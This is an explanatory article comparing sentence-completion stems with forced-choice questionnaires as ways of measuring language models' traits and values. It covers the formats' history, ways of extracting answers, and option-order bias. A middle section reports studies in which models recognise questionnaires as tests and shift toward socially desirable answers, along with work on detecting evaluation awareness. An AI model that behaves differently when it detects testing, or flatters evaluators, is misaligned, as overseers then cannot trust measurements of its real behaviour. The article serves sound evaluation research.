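# Sentence-completion tasks and forced-choice questionnaires as measures of language model behaviour

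## The two formats and how a language model answers them

Researchers give psychological tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out what values, biases or traits show in their text. They use two formats from human psychology. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the model has to answer each item by picking one of the listed options. In a sentence-completion task, the researcher supplies the opening words of a sentence (the stem), such as "We are" or "When I enter a room", and the model continues it in its own words.

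Answers to a questionnaire are easy to count because the researcher fixes the options in advance, but this excludes any answer not on the list. A sentence stem allows almost any answer, so someone must then decide what the answer means.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers call this next-token prediction, and the model produces its answers in both formats this way.

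The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each token's temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that after "When I enter a room, I" only three tokens are possible at temperature 1: "look" at 60%, "feel" at 30% and "smile" at 10%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "look" approaches 100%.

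The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and the spread among them is the sampling variance. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this spread, but it also makes a model that assigns 51% probability to "agree" and 49% to "disagree" look as if it always agrees.

How a model responds also depends on how it was trained. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Further training on instructions and conversations turns it into a chat model, which treats the prompt as a message and replies to it. A chat model that receives a bare stem may ask what the user wants or offer several endings to choose from, so researchers usually add an instruction to finish the sentence.

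For base models, the questionnaire is the awkward format, because it has to be presented as unfinished text. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which compares models' self-reports with their behaviour, uses a prompt for base models that gives a rating scale and a statement, asks for a single number from 1 to 5, and ends with the words "My rating is". This turns the questionnaire item into a sentence stem. The two formats are therefore mechanically similar, and differ in the range of answers the researcher will accept.

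### One trait in five forms

Suppose a researcher wants to know how sociable a model appears. The table gives five ways to ask.

| Form | Example | What the model produces | What the researcher can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert item | "I enjoy meeting new people." Rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). | A number | The average rating, or the probability of each number |
| Paired forced choice | Which is more like you? (a) "I make friends easily." (b) "I keep my promises." | A letter | How often the sociable statement wins |
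| Blank with options | "You ___ start conversations with strangers." Never, rarely, sometimes, often or always? | One of the listed words | The share of runs for each word |
| Open stem | "When I enter a room, I" | The rest of a sentence | Endings that a rater codes as sociable, unsociable or neither |
| Open question | "How would you spend a free Saturday?" | A paragraph or more | Whatever themes a rater codes in the text |

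A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a statement with an ordered rating scale. The whole answer is one token, so if the software exposes the token probabilities, a researcher can calculate the expected rating without running the prompt many times. For example, if the numbers 1 to 5 have probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 30%, the expected rating is 3.95.

The same method works for longer texts. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measures the log-probability a model assigns to each of a set of written responses, which is the sum of the logarithms of the response's token probabilities. The study uses these measurements to derive a profile of the model's values and personality, then compares the profile with the same model's Likert answers.

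The term "sentence completion" is misleading when the model fills the blank from a list of options. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) converts the items of a personality scale into sentences with a gap, which the model fills with a word of frequency or degree. The study calls this sentence completion and argues, partly on that ground, that it suits the way language models generate text. But the model picks from an ordered list, so for scoring purposes this is a Likert item with different labels. The content of the question does change, from whether a description fits to how often a behaviour occurs. That may well be an improvement, but the format doesn't measure what a model writes when there is no list.

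With an open stem, the main work is scoring the completions. The example in the table comes from Skeptic Ink's *Sentence Completion Tasks*, a blog post in which the clinical psychologist Caleb Lack suggests it as a way to detect social anxiety. If a model continues with "look for someone I know", the answer could be sociable or nervous, so a rater needs rules. *Reading Personality* (Joy, 2017) uses college students' completions to develop rules for extraversion, a broader trait that includes sociability. An ending scores +1 if it mentions, for example, enjoying time with friends, playing team sports or being popular, and −1 if it mentions shyness, solitary hobbies or a wish to be left alone. Some rules make surprisingly fine distinctions, such as scoring fear of losing loved ones as +1 but fear of ending up without friends as −1.

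Joy points out that a few endings to an open stem can be so dominant that the task becomes virtually multiple choice. Low temperature makes this worse in a language model, because the model returns its most likely ending nearly every time.

An open question gives the model no sentence to complete. Open answers give the rater more material, but much of it is irrelevant. The format also leaves room for a chat model to reply that it is an AI and that a question about, say, its Saturdays doesn't apply to it. A stem that begins with "I" makes that reply less likely but can't rule it out.

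### Two meanings of "forced choice"

In the broad sense, a forced choice is any item that allows no answer outside a given list. In *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of models' values, the model reads a message and a response and rates how similar the response is to its own thoughts. It must answer with one of six phrases, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and according to the prompt, any other word makes the answer invalid. Likert items with a compulsory rating are forced choices in this sense, which is also the sense used in the term "forced-choice questionnaire".

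Psychometricians, who study the design of psychological tests, often use "forced choice" more narrowly to mean a choice between two or more statements, often ones that sound equally desirable, such as "I make friends easily" and "I keep my promises". This is called "paired forced choice". The statements are matched because a respondent who wants to look good can agree with every flattering Likert item, but can't pick out a flattering answer when the options sound equally good. The same concern applies to models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* argues that standard questionnaires contain explicit cues about what they measure, which allow a model to respond in socially desirable ways.

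The drawback is that the scores become relative. Suppose ten pairs each set a sociable statement against a dependable one, so that the two scores add up to ten for every respondent. A model that scores seven for sociability chose the sociable statement in seven of the ten pairs, but we can't tell from these pairs whether it would rate itself high on both traits or low on both.

### Where the formats come from

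Rating inventories began as a way to process large numbers of people. During the First World War, the psychologist Robert Woodworth wrote a list of questions to screen American recruits for risk of shell shock. He finished too late for the army to use it, but researchers adopted it, and many later inventories descend from it. Robert Bernreuter's inventory had 125 yes-or-no questions and eventually produced six scores, including one for sociability. A 1936 survey of American psychologists found that it was the best-known psychological test. The Big Five Inventory, which researchers now give to language models, comes from the same tradition.

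Sentence completion is the older of the two formats, and Hermann Ebbinghaus used it in 1897 to test reasoning. Keating (1960), in *Self-Referent Versus Other-Referent Incomplete Sentences in Projection*, traces its first use for personality to Arthur Payne in 1928. In the 1940s Julian Rotter and his colleague Willerman wrote a 40-item test for sorting patients in US Army Air Force convalescent hospitals, and Rotter later adapted it for college students as the Incomplete Sentences Blank. In the hospital version, scorers compared each ending with a list of examples and rated it on a seven-point scale from +3 (most conflicted) to −3 (healthiest).

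Jane Loevinger's Washington University Sentence Completion Test measures ego development, meaning how complex a person's way of making sense of self and world has become. Respondents typically complete 36 stems, raters judge the structure of each ending against a long manual, and the ratings combine into one overall stage (Madl and Cook-Greuter, 2026, *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*). Training raters is slow and costly. To be certified in Cook-Greuter's revision of the scoring system, a rater has to reach 85% exact agreement.

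Most clinicians don't score sentence-completion tests by the author's rules. *Sentence Completion Tests* (Holaday, Smith and Sherry, 2000) reports a survey of 100 members of the Society for Personality Assessment, 60 of whom replied. Rotter's test was the most popular. Of the 39 who answered whether they scored adults' tests by the author's rules, seven said yes, six said sometimes and 26 said no. The tests' popularity among clinicians is therefore poor evidence that they measure well, because most users were reading the endings for clues rather than measuring anything.

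### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes its incidental features. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Test developers usually express both as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Rotter's hospital test gives an example of each. Seven judges scored the same fifty records, and their scores correlated at .89 on average, which is a measure of reliability between scorers. The scores also correlated at .61 with clinical psychologists' estimates of how disturbed the patients were, which is evidence of validity. Keating reports that clinicians at another hospital rated the tests on a four-step scale of disturbance instead of using the more objective scoring method. Agreement between them was lower, at .68, and the correlation with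 the admitting diagnosis was only about .40. The criterion differed as well as the scoring, so the comparison isn't clean, but less reliable scores would be expected to have lower validity. In the standard theory of tests, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of .49 limits the correlation to .70.

Agreement between scorers is only one kind of reliability. Holaday and colleagues list correlations of just .38 to .54 for people who took Rotter's test again after six months to three years, though some of those people will really have changed. A language model's score can also be affected by incidental features such as the wording around the item and random sampling of the output. Validity depends on whether a model that scores as sociable on the test also produces sociable text elsewhere.

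### Does a completion reveal anything that a direct answer would not?

Many of the people who developed sentence-completion tests thought the tests could reveal things that questionnaires miss. Amanda Rohde, who revised Payne's test, held that questionnaires put people on the defensive, whereas completions bring out needs and attitudes they are unwilling or unable to express directly. This view rests on the projective hypothesis that people put something of their own personality into how they interpret ambiguous material.

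Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, distinguish a strong version of the idea from a weak one. Freud's version, in which people unconsciously attribute their own bad traits to others, has done poorly in the laboratory. The weak version holds only that needs and experiences colour how people interpret things, and hardly anybody disputes it. But the weak version doesn't give Rohde what she wanted. Needs and experiences colour a plain answer to a plain question too. (The same authors do single out Loevinger's test as a possible exception to their doubts about using lesser-studied projective techniques in routine practice.)

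Comparing completions with self-reports also doesn't show whether completions reveal something hidden. In 1941 Irving Lorge and Edward Thorndike gave people 240 items to complete quickly with one word each, and found correlations of around zero with self-ratings and direct questions. We should expect this result whether completions reveal something hidden or nothing at all, and Keating notes that the scoring was very unreliable. High correlations wouldn't help either, because they suggest that a cheaper questionnaire would have measured the same thing. Joy's extraversion ratings correlated with self-reported extraversion at .80 in the group of students whose answers he used to build the scoring rules, then at .48 in a second group and .24 in a third.

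It would help to find a third measure that completions predict better than self-reports do, and Joy has a few such results. Extraversion rated from completions correlated at −.41 with a symptom scale for feeling disliked or inferior around other people, while self-reported extraversion correlated at −.17. But the symptom scale was itself a questionnaire, so these students were evidently willing to report such feelings when asked directly. His best case concerns psychoticism, a trait that combines coldness and hostility with odd thinking. Ratings from completions correlated at .71 with the originality of short poems, and self-reports at .40. However, only 40 students wrote poems, and completions may have predicted originality better simply because they allowed topics, such as strange ideas, that the questionnaire did not cover. Joy, McCloskey and McDermut (2025), in *Reading Patients' Personalities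 the Sentence Completion Way*, have since found that the extraversion ratings also correlate with relevant variables in two clinical samples totalling 120 patients. This supports the scoring system but does not settle whether sentence completion taps explicit or implicit processes. In 2017 Joy wrote that the answer "is not known" and that sentence completion probably draws on both.

A researcher doesn't need a theory of the unconscious to ask whether a language model's sentence completions agree with its questionnaire answers. Suppose further training has taught a chat model to describe itself as friendly, and it rates every sociability item at 5. Its completions of "When I enter a room, I" may or may not also describe someone sociable, and a few hundred of them would be enough to start finding out.

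## Choosing a format: is sentence completion closer to natural language use?

A common argument for sentence completion is that it is a more natural task for a language model than a questionnaire. A task can be natural because it resembles the model's training text or because it resembles what people ask of the model in everyday use. A bare stem such as "We are" resembles training text, but it is much less clear that it is closer to everyday use than a survey item is. Resemblance to everyday use usually matters more because, as Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, most research on models' values and opinions starts from worries about real applications.

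### Closeness to the training text

Language models learn by continuing text, and they continue text both when they complete a sentence stem and when they answer a Likert item with "4". The simplest argument for stems, that they suit models trained this way, therefore applies to Likert items too.

Training text contains questionnaires, which weakens the case for sentence stems on the grounds that they may resemble that text more closely. According to *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), most of the models tested had already been trained on well-known inventories. Old sentence-completion tests have the same problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, a set of tests built from sentence stems, ambiguous pictures and inkblots, found signs that models had been trained on the classical versions, so they wrote 97 new stems.

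Training also continues after the next-token stage. Olmo 3's developers published the model at several points in its training, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares the base model with three later versions: one that learned from example answers, one that learned to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and one that learned to reason at length before answering. By the end of such a process, the model rarely receives a half-finished sentence with no instruction, so the argument from training works best for base models.

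A more practical argument concerns base models, which often can't answer a questionnaire unless its items are reworded as unfinished text. When Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave personality items to base models in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, the models continued with more questions. *MindShift* (2025) instead has both base and chat models complete each questionnaire statement with "true" or "false". *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reports questionnaire scores for base models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, though the scores changed with the order of the options, which makes them unreliable.

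Sentence stems still have a small advantage because a base model can continue one without special wording. This advantage shrinks when a researcher compares a base model with the chat model made from it, because the instruction added for the chat model makes the two prompts differ anyway.

### Closeness to what users ask

Röttger and colleagues object to questionnaires because people do raise controversial subjects with chatbots, but seldom as multiple-choice survey items. This is a good objection, but it supports sentence completion only if people send chatbots sentences to finish.

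People mostly don't ask chatbots to complete sentences. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of conversations. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that the sample covered about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. It also reports that practical guidance stayed at around 29%, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% over a year, and writing fell from 36% to 24%.

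The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for ‘practical guidance’* reports that about two-thirds of writing requests ask the model to edit, summarise, translate or criticise existing text. If a quarter of messages concern writing and a third of those ask for something new, roughly 8% of messages ask for new text, which seems to be the use closest to sentence completion. Even these messages are usually requests, such as "write a cover letter for this job", rather than half-sentences for the model to finish. The sample covers only consumer accounts, so business use could differ.

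Multiple choice may be closer to natural use than sentence completion. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that tutoring makes up about 10% of all messages, and some students presumably paste in exam questions with their options. It would still be strange for a user to ask a model to rate "I enjoy meeting new people" from 1 to 5, or to send it the unfinished sentence "When I enter a room, I".

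A sentence stem is realistic for some products, such as an email program that suggests the end of a sentence. For a chatbot, the realistic format is an open answer to the kind of request that users make, and Röttger and colleagues accordingly recommend tests that match likely user behaviour in a specific application. An artificial test can still be good, but its defenders have to show that it predicts something, because they can't appeal to naturalness.

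### Do questionnaires invite flattering answers?

Another argument for stems is that a model can recognise a questionnaire as a test and give answers that sound good. Psychologists call this tendency in people social desirability bias.

The best-known experiment is by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People generally see high scores on the first four as desirable and a high score on neuroticism as undesirable. The researchers varied the number of items in each prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new session for each batch so that the model could not see items from earlier batches.

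With one item per prompt, GPT-4 scored 2.87 out of 5 for neuroticism. With 20 items, it scored 2.02, and its scores for the other four traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large. All the models shifted in the same direction, though some, such as Llama 2, shifted only slightly.

Salecha and colleagues suggest that the number of items matters because more items make the test easier to recognise. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey over 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its scores shifted even with a single item, by about as much as when it saw five items together. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because the prompt was hardly any longer. Paraphrasing the items and changing their order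 made little difference. Rewording every item in the opposite direction roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain all of it.

These models are now several generations old. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, ran a similar test on four somewhat newer models, using questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers became significantly more socially desirable when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. On the drinking questionnaire, though, the same model reported drinking more alcohol when it saw all the items.

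O'Malley's numbers make it doubtful that the one-item answers are the accurate ones and the rest are distorted. The prompts told each model to answer as a random member of the public, and the average depression score in the general population is about 3. On three of the four questionnaires, every model came closer to the published population average when the items were presented together. The one-item answers may partly reflect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale when the prompt gives little information. O'Malley raises this possibility for the anxiety and depression items. GPT-4's one-item scores in the earlier experiment were also near the middle, between 2.87 and 3.64.

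Even if the bias is real, it isn't an argument for free text, because it can be reduced while keeping the listed options. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a forced-choice test from 30 pairs of statements that sound almost equally desirable. Nine models played 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles, answering once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. The second instruction shifted Likert scores greatly in all nine models. It shifted the paired scores substantially less, and these still largely recovered the intended profiles. The experiment measures how far models can present themselves favourably when instructed to, which may differ from how far they do so unprompted.

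### Is a stem any harder to recognise?

Stems could still have an advantage if models were less likely to recognise them as tests. No study appears to have directly compared how often models recognise open stems and questionnaire items as tests, so the evidence has to come from related research.

Some indirect evidence favours sentence completion. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tests whether models can tell which trait or value an item measures. Models often could with established items, such as one about agreeableness that contains the word "forgiving", but they performed near chance with realistic pairs of a situation and a response. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), similarly describes work in which models avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but showed them in response to indirect prompts.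 Neither result comes from open stems, and stems vary in how obvious their purpose is. The purpose of "When I enter a room, I" is less obvious than that of "I am a sociable person", but the purpose of "My greatest fear is" is easy to guess.

Test designers can hide the trait they are measuring more easily than they can hide that the model is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

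Several of the questions that Li and colleagues put to the models would count against a bare stem such as "I am", because nobody needs to know how it ends. For example, they ask whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anybody, and whether the value of the exchange lies in the response or in what it reveals about the model. However, their benchmark can't settle which format is closer to natural use. Its test transcripts include both survey items and the openings of sentences that may lead to toxic text, but Li and colleagues don't report separate detection rates for the two. They also drew on the same collection of sentence openings for their real-use transcripts.

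The best evidence in favour of stems concerns layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real user requests, then had another model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, for example with four lettered options. The classifier labelled 94.5% of these as tests, but almost none of the requests that had only been made more formal. Questionnaires with lettered options share this layout, unlike stems. However, the classifier made these errors, not Llama, and the error rate fell to 7.2% when the classifier was trained on examples in which layout didn't indicate purpose. The activations therefore contained other information about purpose, and we can't conclude that Llama itself treats every list of options as a test.

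Researchers can't tell from a completion whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models they studied, and even of Olmo 3's base versions, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it was under evaluation. Their test prompts also differed from ordinary ones in layout, so Devbunova's worry applies to them. A completion of "I am" that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model responded as it would have in ordinary use.

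*GenPT* comes closest to directly comparing how pressure affects sentence completions and questionnaire answers. Wang and colleagues had models play characters with known levels of depression and suicide risk, and told them they were in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. Of the suicide questionnaire answers that changed, 71% moved in the healthier direction in the job interview and 88% did in the counselling session. The *GenPT* results showed no such consistent pattern.

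But they were also very noisy. For depression and suicide risk, agreement between the scores with and without the added setting was around zero or negative, which the researchers attribute to the small sample of 15 characters. Scores that vary at random would also show no consistent shift in either direction. In one case the result was worse than the questionnaire's. With one of the three scoring models, 82% of the changes in depression scores during the job interview were in the healthier direction, compared with 52% for the questionnaire. *GenPT* pools stems with pictures and inkblots, so we can't tell how the stems did alone.

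Researchers sometimes tell the model that it is being tested. The "neutral" template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) opens with "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire." In the Salecha experiment, an announcement of this kind was enough to shift GPT-4's answer to a single item. Researchers lose nothing by leaving out this line, or one that introduces a stem as part of a sentence-completion test.

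Even a prompt that doesn't look like a test may affect what it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked internal measures of states such as wellbeing in eight models during conversations. Asking a model to rate how happy it was shifted these measures by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the user's next ordinary message. Asking about the length of its last response shifted them by the same amount. An instruction to finish a sentence also interrupts the conversation, so it may shift these measures too.

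### Answers that no option covers

The most convincing argument against listed options is that free text can express neutrality, ambivalence or a view that the researcher didn't think of. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 responses that fitted none of the four options on a political questionnaire. In 63% of them the model argued both sides, and in 95% it stressed that it could not express an opinion. The responses were too varied for a longer list of options to capture easily.

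Adding an answer option helps a little. The prompt in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) allows "N/A" for items that have no stable equivalent in an AI model. This works for a statement about enjoying parties, for example, but not for ambivalence, since "this doesn't apply to me" and "both sides have a point" are different answers.

Sentence stems may not be much better than forced-choice items at capturing ambivalence, because their grammar constrains the answer before the model writes anything. "Taxes on the rich are" calls for a brief verdict, and "My greatest fear is" presupposes that there is one. A model can get around this by writing "a subject on which people disagree", but an open question makes that easier and leaves room for the reasons. The argument for free text therefore supports open questions more than stems. With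 either format, raters have to record ambivalence separately, because scoring balanced and irrelevant answers together as "neither" discards the information that justified using free text.

### What questionnaires do better

Questionnaires come with human data for comparison. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports Big Five Inventory results for three OpenAI models, with 20 runs each, beside published human averages. GPT-5 scored 2.11 for neuroticism, just over one human standard deviation below the human average of 3.04. A researcher who writes new sentence stems has no human average to compare with until someone collects completions from people and scores them by the same rules. The questionnaire comparison needs care, because social desirability bias would also produce a low neuroticism score.

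Questionnaires are also easier to score. A 44-item inventory run 20 times yields 880 numbers, and anyone who averages them will get the same result. Completions need a rater, and when there are many, the rater is often another language model, called an LLM judge. *GenPT* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Wang and colleagues kept the responses fixed and changed only the model that interpreted them. One model identified the right level of suicide risk for six of the 15 characters, another for four and the third for one. The questionnaire was right for three, and guessing among the four levels would average just under four, so none of the methods worked well. On the Big Five, where the aim was to recover a character's known traits, the questionnaire was right 37% of the time and the three judges between 24% and 33%.

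Finally, a questionnaire fixes the topic. Every model that rates "I keep my promises" is responding to a statement about promises, but when models complete "We are", one may write about a nation and another about a software company. This variety helps a researcher who wants to know which topics models raise unprompted, but most of the completions would be useless for comparing attitudes to immigration.

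### Matching the format to the research question

The choice depends on the kind of model and on what the researcher wants to conclude about it.

| Research question | Format to start with | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How do a model's scores compare with people's? | Likert questionnaire with published human data | Give the items both singly and together, without announcing a test |
| Which traits does a chat model favour when all the options sound good? | Paired forced choice | Match the statements for desirability |
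| What does a base model associate with a group or phrase? | Open stem | Use new stems, not ones from published tests |
| How did further training change those associations? | Open stem, given to both the base and the chat model | Check whether the chat model's added instruction changes the result |
| What will an autocomplete tool suggest? | Open stem | Place it in the kind of document where people use the tool |
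| What does a chatbot tell users about a disputed subject? | Open answer | Model the requests on real conversations |

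## Running a forced-choice questionnaire

To run a forced-choice questionnaire, a researcher chooses the items, writes an instruction, lays out the options, extracts an answer from the model, decides how to treat refusals and computes a score. Most avoidable errors come from how the researcher lays out the options and extracts the answer.

### Items and instructions

The questionnaire should contain about as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, raises the trait score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it. If all the items are forward-keyed, a model that agrees with everything looks the same as a model with a high level of the trait.

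Many items written for people also presuppose a body or a social life. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, avoided this by turning questionnaire items into requests for advice. "I'm outgoing and sociable" became a scenario in which someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options are sociable and two are solitary. The model's advice shows the trait without the model having to describe itself, but researchers can no longer compare its score with published human averages.

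The instruction should specify whether the model is answering for itself or for an assigned character, and what form the answer should take. One prompt in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, like the one in *Value Portrait*, lists the permitted phrases and says that an answer with any other words is invalid.

Such guidance helps a little. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for giving questionnaires to models, compared three instructions on five models. With wording meant for people, 1.99% of the answers matched none of the options. Adding guidance for language models reduced this to 1.53%, and also asking for JSON, a standard data format, reduced it to 1.17%. Almost none of the answers were refusals, perhaps because the models were playing named characters.

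### Four ways to obtain the answer

The method that takes the least computation is to read the probabilities of the first token of the reply. If the options are A and B, the researcher compares the probabilities of those two letters and gets the whole distribution over the options from one run. However, a chat model may not begin with a letter. If the first token is "I" with 90% probability, "A" with 6% and "B" with 2%, rescaling the two letters gives 75% for A and 25% for B, even though the model would usually have started a sentence, possibly to say that it has no opinion. Researchers should therefore report how much probability the options had before rescaling. They can also supply opening words such as "My answer is", as *The Personality Illusion* does for base models.

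The second method computes the probability of each full option by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which matters when options start with the same word. Suppose the first token is "Strongly" at 40%, "Agree" at 35%, "Disagree" at 15% and "Neither" at 10%, and "Strongly" is followed by "agree" 70% of the time and "disagree" 30% of the time. "Strongly" is the most likely first token, but two options start with it. "Strongly agree" has a probability of 28%, so "Agree" is the most likely full option. Multiplication favours shorter options, so many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This gives 53% for "Strongly agree" and 35% for "Agree", so "Strongly agree" now ranks first.

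The third method is constrained output. At each step, the software blocks every token that could not lead to one of the listed options, so the answer is always valid. However, the model also cannot refuse, and it may pick an option that it would not have given in an open-ended answer.

Finally, the researcher can let the model reply freely and then map the text to an option. This keeps refusals and hedges visible, but the mapping can go wrong. For example, the reply "My answer is neither Option 1 nor 4. My answer is Item 5" mentions three options but chooses only one. Schelb and colleagues trained a classifier to handle such replies, but on 484 replies they had labelled by hand, it did substantially worse than a rule that counts the words each option shares with the reply.

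### How much the method matters

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, October 2025) compared eight extraction methods using 32 million simulated survey answers. The researchers tested ten open-weight models, counting twice the two that they ran both with and without reasoning. Each prompt described a real survey respondent from the United States or Germany and asked how that person would answer a political question. The researchers presented the answer options in four formats, with or without letter or number labels and in the original or reverse order.

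The table shows how well the answers agreed across the four layouts for four of the methods, measured by Fleiss's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Columns give model size in billions of parameters.

| Method | 1–3 | 7–8 | 32–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
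| Constrained choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, constrained choice and free text were far more stable than first-token probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues suspect that first-token probabilities reflect a bias towards options such as "A". No method was stable for the smallest models.

The researchers also compared the simulated answers with the real ones. On three surveys about voting, constrained choice scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher than first-token probabilities on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. On the fourth, which used five-point rating scales, the gain was only 0.015 and not statistically significant. Personality questionnaires mostly use rating scales, so the large gains on voting may not carry over to them. Accuracy in predicting a German voter's answers also doesn't show which method best captures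 a model's own tendencies. The stability results are more relevant, because the layout of the options shouldn't change the answer whether the model is simulating a voter or answering as itself.

The comparison did not include full-option probabilities, but a study by Shen and co-authors did. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, describes that study, which gave the World Values Survey to ten models. Shen and co-authors found that every method was volatile, but that a length-corrected measure of the full option's probability was the most robust. The best method is therefore unsettled, but constrained choice is a sensible default for larger models because it is stable and needs far less computing time than free text. A smaller free-text run on the same items will show how often the model would have refused.

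### Option-order and label bias

A model may favour an option because it comes first or because its label is "A". In an ordinary list the first option is also labelled "A", so the researcher has to vary the order and the labels separately to distinguish the two biases.

In 2024, Zheng and co-authors tested whether models favour certain options because of their letters or their positions. According to Didenko and colleagues, Zheng's team used 1,000 four-option questions on which an unbiased model would choose each letter about equally often. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. Moving the letters to different positions changed the bias little, but removing them reduced it a lot, which suggests that the letters were the main cause. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, removing them cut the bias score for GPT-3.5 from 5.5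 to 1.0. The score for the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct only fell from 28.7 to 13.7, so removing the letters is not a complete solution.

In an early study of survey questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and co-authors found that 43 models tended to choose the answer labelled "A". After they adjusted for the order and labels of the answers, the models' responses moved towards uniformly random ones, so much of what had looked like opinion came from the preference for "A".

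The average effect of option order can be much smaller in recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines models' tendency to go along with the user, ran each item 21 times in one order and 12 times in the reverse order. The preference for the first option averaged 2.1 percentage points, and in 82.7% of item-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. But the direction of the bias could depend on the type of question. In follow-up questions, GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly and towards the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice.

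Reversing the answer scale can have a large effect on a small model's answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), it changed the average answer from a version of Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on single items, so researchers can't rely on the average when discussing individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that presenting the options in a single order misstated the overall share of abstentions by 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the items, option order alone determined whether the model abstained or answered.

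### What counterbalancing recovers

Suppose a model has to choose between "I make friends easily" and "I keep my promises", and the researcher runs both orders many times.

| | Option A | Option B | Model picks "A" | Model picks "friends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | friends | promises | 70% | 70% |
| Second order | promises | friends | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | | 60% | 60% |

The first order alone suggests a clear preference for the sociable statement, and the second alone suggests none. The average of the two is 60%. If the two influences add up, the model has a 10-point preference for the sociable statement and a 10-point bias towards "A", which reinforce each other in the first order and cancel out in the second.

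The average across the two orders can mislead when the bias is very strong. A model that always picks "A" averages 50% for each statement, as does a model that is indifferent, so researchers should report the difference between the orders along with the average. Swapping the statements also leaves the label "A" in first place, so averaging cancels the combined effect of label and position without showing which of them caused the bias.

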